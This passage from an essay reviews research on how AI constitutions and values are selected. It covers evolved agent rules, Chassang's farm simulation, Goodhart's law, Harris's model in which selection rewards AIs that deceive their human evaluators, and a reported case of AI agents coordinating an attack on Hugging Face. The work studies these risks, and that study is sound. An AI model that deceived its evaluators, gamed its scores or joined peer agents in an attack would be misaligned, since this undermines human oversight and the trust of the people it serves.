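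Survival is part of the score, so the formula partly measures fitness. But in this game survival couldn't distinguish between the three peaceful or mostly peaceful constitutions. The Overseer eliminated four agents under each constitution, so each constitution got 0.1 points for the two who remained. It eliminated the worst-off whatever the rules were, although Kumar and colleagues say the survival term reflects concern for them. The evolved rule about staying above the elimination level can't save everyone, because some agent always has the smallest total.

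Kumar and colleagues also tried 27 combinations of weights. The evolved rules always came first, followed by the helpful, harmless and honest rules and then the adversarial ones. No positive weights could have reversed this order, because each of these constitutions did at least as well as the next on all three measures, so the test is less reassuring than it seems. Claude's constitution led to more productivity but also more conflict than the helpful, harmless and honest one, so it would fall behind if conflict had more than about 2.3 times the weight of productivity.

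Changing the weights also can't show what the formula leaves out. The score has no term for honesty, and none of the seven winning rules requires it. An agent that misled its teammates would lower the score only if the lie reduced output, caused deaths or started a fight.

### Rules that the agents voted for

Human groups such as the fishers of Alanya have worked out rules among themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tested whether AI agents could do the same. Some societies of agents had no constitution, and some had to follow an evolved one. In the rest, each agent could propose up to two amendments every ten turns, and a majority vote decided which to adopt. The researchers used a version of the same score in a grid world, a public goods game and a trading market.

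In the public goods game, each agent had 10 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied the shared pool by 1.5. Agents could also pay to punish one another. The evolved rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and punish anyone who didn't. Societies with these rules scored 0.472, compared with 0.376 for societies that made their own rules. Evolved rules also did best in the grid world, but no method made a significant difference in the trading market, where what counted as a good deal depended on each trader's private preferences.

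Niranjani and colleagues report that none of the 30 deliberating societies proposed costly punishment. The societies preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness, though one of their rules set a 5% penalty for contributing too little. The researchers think a self-governing group is reluctant to pass sanctions against its own members.

The researchers then changed the multiplier but kept the evolved rules the same. At 0.75, the pool loses a quarter of what agents put into it, so everyone does best if nobody contributes.

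| Pool multiplier | No constitution | Rules the agents voted for | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules went from best to worst because they required agents to keep contributing, and to keep punishing anyone who stopped, even after contributing had become harmful. This is another case of cultural mismatch. The agents who wrote their own rules could see the multiplier and adapt to it. Niranjani and colleagues suggest evolving an initial set of rules and then letting agents amend them.

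The score hardly reflected the harm. If every agent obeys the evolved rules, each earns 15 tokens a round when the multiplier is 1.5 and 7.5 when it is 0.75, yet the average score under those rules rose slightly, from 0.470 to 0.477.

In the grid world, productivity under the evolved rules averaged 0.916. Half of that is 0.458, which was the entire score, so survival added nothing. The figures for the deliberating societies also fit only if nobody survived. Niranjani and colleagues say that two of the six agents should remain, but this version lasted 80 turns, long enough for an Overseer that removes one agent every ten turns to remove them all. If it did, a society in which everyone died got a "stability score" of 0.458, while the helpful, harmless and honest society in the earlier grid world scored 0.249 with two survivors.

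### When resources buy copies

In those experiments, the researchers decided which constitutions to copy. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang asks what happens when agents can use their own resources to spread. His simulation has 100 farms, each run by an AI agent. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a barley farm and a hops farm have to trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion.

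Every round, 40 farms close and 40 new ones open. Each new farm inherits the constitution of an existing farm, its parent, and farms that invest more are more likely to become parents. The agents also revise their constitutions each round, and the simulation sometimes replaces a principle with a new one.

Beer sent to humans buys no farms, so selection works against generosity. Suppose 99 farms send half their beer to humans and one sends none. Suppose also that harvests are equal, everyone trades, and nobody revises anything. The selfish farm is then twice as likely as any other to win each new farm, and on average its constitution will govern most of the farms within 15 rounds.

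Chassang tested whether agents could protect the norm of sharing by refusing to trade with those who broke it. All four of his starting constitutions included an instruction to share. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 rounds.

| Whom agents trade with | Beer sent to humans | Beer invested in expansion | Share sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 2,371 | 14,645 | 13.9% |
| Only those who share | 3,412 | 12,376 | 21.6% |
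| Only those who share and are selective themselves | 3,472 | 9,562 | 26.7% |
| The same, but with looser rules when sharing is rare | 4,334 | 8,828 | 33.0% |

The farms that traded with anyone produced the most beer and invested the most, but sent the least to humans. Selective trading helped but didn't stop the decline in sharing, and it wasted crops when farms couldn't agree to trade. In the last 20 rounds, the share sent to humans averaged about 6% under the first three constitutions, which had all begun by telling agents to send at least half. Sharing also declined under the fourth, but remained higher throughout.

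Chassang explains the collapse with a simpler model in which farms are either selfish or strict. Strict farms send a share s of their beer to humans and refuse to trade with selfish ones. If a share u of all farms is selfish, a selfish farm invests u on average and a strict farm invests (1 − s)(1 − u). When s is one half, selfish farms grow faster once they make up more than a third of the total, while strict farms must make up more than two thirds to grow faster.

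This is the same kind of imbalance that made the canal convention fragile, and random changes have a similar effect. When changes from one type to the other are equally likely in both directions and very rare, the long-run share of strict farms among N farms is:

(1 − s)^(N−1) ÷ [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

With ten farms and s equal to one half, that is 1 in 513. The farms in the last row of the table avoid some of this disadvantage by giving less and excluding fewer partners when they are in the minority.

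Chassang's model describes a speculative future in which AI agents control nearly all production and can read one another's constitutions. Still, it shows that a norm can lose even if every agent starts with it and nobody chooses a bad measure of success. The only measure in the game is how many farms end up being run under a constitution.

### Goodhart's law

Like invested beer, the stability score in Kumar and colleagues' search acted as fitness, because constitutions with higher scores left more descendants. Any score that people use to decide which rules to copy acts as fitness, whatever they meant it to measure. By the Price equation, selection raises the average of a trait only if the trait is positively correlated with the score. Selection therefore won't favour honesty if it makes no difference to the score, and will remove it if honest agents score lower because they waste turns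 explaining themselves.

This is why Goodhart's law matters here. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the examples of teachers who prepare pupils for a particular exam instead of helping them understand the subject, and scientists who split one good paper into several poor ones because employers count publications.

A measure can mislead even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Let each candidate's score be its true value plus an error, where the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The expected true value of a candidate that scores m is then:

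m × (variance of true value) ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the variances are equal, the expected true value is m/2, so a candidate that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. If the error's variance is four times as large, the expected true value is m/5, or 2 for the same candidate. High scorers tend to be both better and luckier than average, and luck accounts for more of their lead when the score is noisier.

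A noisier score also makes the winner look better. Suppose true values have a variance of 1 and a search picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates. With an error variance of 1, the winner averages a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. With an error variance of 4, its average score rises to about 7.2, but its average true value falls to about 1.4. The effect was mild for Kumar and colleagues' winning constitution, which scored 0.577 during the search but averaged 0.556 over ten runs.

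In this example, selection still helps, because the winner is better than a random candidate. But a larger search can pick a worse winner when a few candidates exploit a flaw in the scoring. Suppose the error variance is 1 and one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug that adds 100 points without adding any value. A search through 100 candidates will usually miss the bug, and its winner has an expected true value of about 1.6. A search through 10,000 will almost certainly find about ten candidates that exploit the bug, and the highest-scoring of those will win, with an expected true value of about 1.1.

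### Deception and objective criteria

AI systems could also cheat by deceiving the people who evaluate them. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris (2026) models a future in which AIs design their successors and an AI's fitness is the amount of computing power humans give it. Biological mutations are small and random, but an AI might design a successor very different from itself, so Harris represents evolution as a path along an endlessly branching tree of programs.

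Fitness may not rise in this model, because an AI can design worse successors. Harris proves that fitness does approach the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Locked copies preserve the best designs found so far, and those designs eventually crowd out the rest.

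He then supposes that human evaluators reward an AI for its real capability and also, without realising it, for how well it deceives them:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

If capability can add up to 10 points to an AI's fitness and deception up to 4, the maximum fitness is 14, and only an AI with the most of both can reach it. When the two conditions hold, average fitness approaches 14, so average deception must approach its maximum too. Selection for capability doesn't eliminate deception, because an honest AI with perfect capability still scores 4 points less than an equally capable AI with maximum deception.

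The proof assumes that an AI can have any combination of the two traits, and that deception doesn't affect its ability to design capable successors. If deception took effort away from useful work, selection would favour whichever mixture gave the highest total, which might include very little deception. The model also omits communication between AIs and any change in how people evaluate them. Its main point, that selection favours lying when a lie raises an AI's evaluation and has no drawback, doesn't depend on these details.

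Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage an AI gains by fooling people. He accepts that it would not end reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what the score's designers wanted.

The remedy covers how to measure an AI's performance, but not what to measure. Kumar and colleagues' score is objective in Harris's sense, since a program can count deposits, survivors and attacks without relying on anyone's opinion. But someone had to decide to give productivity a weight of 0.5 and honesty none. Citizens would face the same kind of choice under Hanson's proposed outcome measure for governments. Harris's results make the choice more important, because usefulness to humans enters his model only through its relationship with fitness. Selection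 will favour the highest-scoring AIs even if they are, on average, worse for people than AIs with middling scores.

Taking people out of the evaluation also removes a check on the score. If a society scored well while all its members died, a human observer would probably notice that something was wrong with the score, but an automated evaluation would copy the society's constitution. Human judges can be deceived, but they can object to things the formula leaves out. As a compromise, automated tests could determine which AIs to copy and people could change the tests, though AIs would then gain from misleading those people.

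### Culture without human carriers

Societies also select norms without anyone choosing a score. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could weaken the forces that have kept this process roughly compatible with human interests. The paper argues that cultural evolution "doesn't inherently optimize for human thriving," but that its dependence on people has limited the damage. A belief that killed or impoverished everyone who held it would run out of believers, and their community would tend to lose out to others.

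If AI systems come to write, recommend and discuss much of a society's culture, an idea could keep spreading even as it ruined the people exposed to it. AI could also produce and test new ideas much faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones.

Kulveit and colleagues call the existing protection imperfect, and the history of genital cutting and raiding suggests that it is weak. The norms it has ruled out are mostly those that destroy their followers quickly. But it is still worth having, because much of the overlap between fitness and well-being depends on it. Handwashing, for example, helps a community grow because living people carry on its culture.

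Something like cultural transmission between AI agents has already happened. Chassang cites reports on an attack against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents used a shared message board to exchange discoveries and coordinate. One agent passed on a mistaken belief about how their task would be scored, and its successors accepted it. Some agents objected, including one that wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. Another went ahead partly because its peers were doing so. The reports contain no evidence that agents made full copies of themselves, but ideas and methods spread between them, as norms do between people of the same generation.

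AI assistants might also slow cultural change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model people whose assistants learn their values and then influence them. In the model, each society's "optimal" values are those that bring its members the most utility under current conditions. People gradually move towards these values as conditions change, but an assistant that has learned a user's old values pulls the user back towards them.

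A simplified case with one value and no influence from friends shows the size of the effect. Suppose the optimal value moves by 0.01 each month, and a person closes a tenth of the gap each month by learning from experience. That person stays 0.1 behind the optimal value. Now add an assistant that each month corrects a twentieth of the error in its picture of the person and pulls the person a tenth of the way towards that picture. The person ends up 0.3 behind. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users' values change.

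Whether the delay is bad depends on what "optimal" means. Tomašev and colleagues allow that utility could represent happiness or a society's fitness and success at coordinating, and these can differ. In a slaveholding society, the values that brought a free person the most success might have included accepting slavery. An assistant that kept an abolitionist from adapting to such a society would have lowered the abolitionist's utility but done some good. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making ethical prescriptions, and that resisting a society's norms can be morally necessary.

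### Where an AI's values could come from

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes in *Aligning to Virtues* that developers give AIs virtues such as integrity, kindness and dutifulness. He thinks that an AI devoted to achieving particular outcomes would seek power to achieve them, that fixed rules are too rigid, and that a perfectly obedient AI would help its user harm others. He also argues that people agree more about virtues than about outcomes, though a reader replies that they agree mostly on the words and not on how to apply them.

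In the comments, Wei Dai asks where new virtues would come from, since cultural evolution produced the old ones. If people or AIs worked out which virtues had the best consequences, they would be relying on the outcome-based ethics that Ngo wants to avoid. Ngo recommends a mixture of deferring to the processes that produced existing virtues, building AIs with different virtues and letting the popular ones grow, comparing new virtues with qualities people already value, and thinking about consequences.

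Dai points out that those processes included conquest, and that people often copied powerful cultures out of fear. Ngo answers that deferring to cultural evolution might just mean trying less hard to build a single global culture, so that more variety can develop. He thinks wars of conquest are bad, but "not arbitrarily bad", because they can move resources from dysfunctional cultures to functional ones. He adds that there is some Goodharting in what counts as functional.

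That is a large qualification. The Nuer were more functional than the Dinka if "functional" means better at taking land, and a war can't test much else. Letting AIs with different virtues compete for users would be far more humane, but it would select for whatever attracts users, and a flattering AI might easily attract more of them than an honest one. Of Ngo's suggestions, comparing new virtues with qualities people already value comes closest to judging worth, but its results can only be as good as those values.

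Other writers on AI safety want to find human values through evolutionary psychology, which explains people's preferences by the advantages they gave our ancestors. An AI meant to serve people could treat their values as a scientific question. This would produce only a partial ranking, since exterminating humanity clearly goes against evolved preferences, but those preferences don't settle many choices between societies. Supporters say this approach describes what people value, and don't claim to derive what is right from it.

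Evolved preferences, however, are themselves stand-ins for fitness. Heylighen explains that a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste does in advance what natural selection would otherwise do by killing the animal. Such stand-ins can fail when the environment changes, as people's love of sugar does in a supermarket. An AI that served every evolved preference would supply the sugar, and it would also have to deal with people's readiness to favour their own group, which may be as much part of human nature as kindness. To decide which preferences to indulge, people would have to reflect on which ones they want to keep. Evolutionary psychology can inform that reflection but can't replace it.

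Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, are more worried about aligning AI with human preferences. They argue that, given humanity's moral record, doing so "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". They also don't think it is obvious what people should align AI with instead. Debunking arguments like Street's make it harder to choose an alternative, because people have to judge any alternative with faculties that evolution and culture have also shaped.

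The record they have in mind is partly a record of whose preferences counted. An AI that served the preferences of Jamaican planters in 1800 would have helped them produce more sugar and catch more runaways. One that gave equal weight to the preferences of the people enslaved on their estates would have had good reason to help end slavery.
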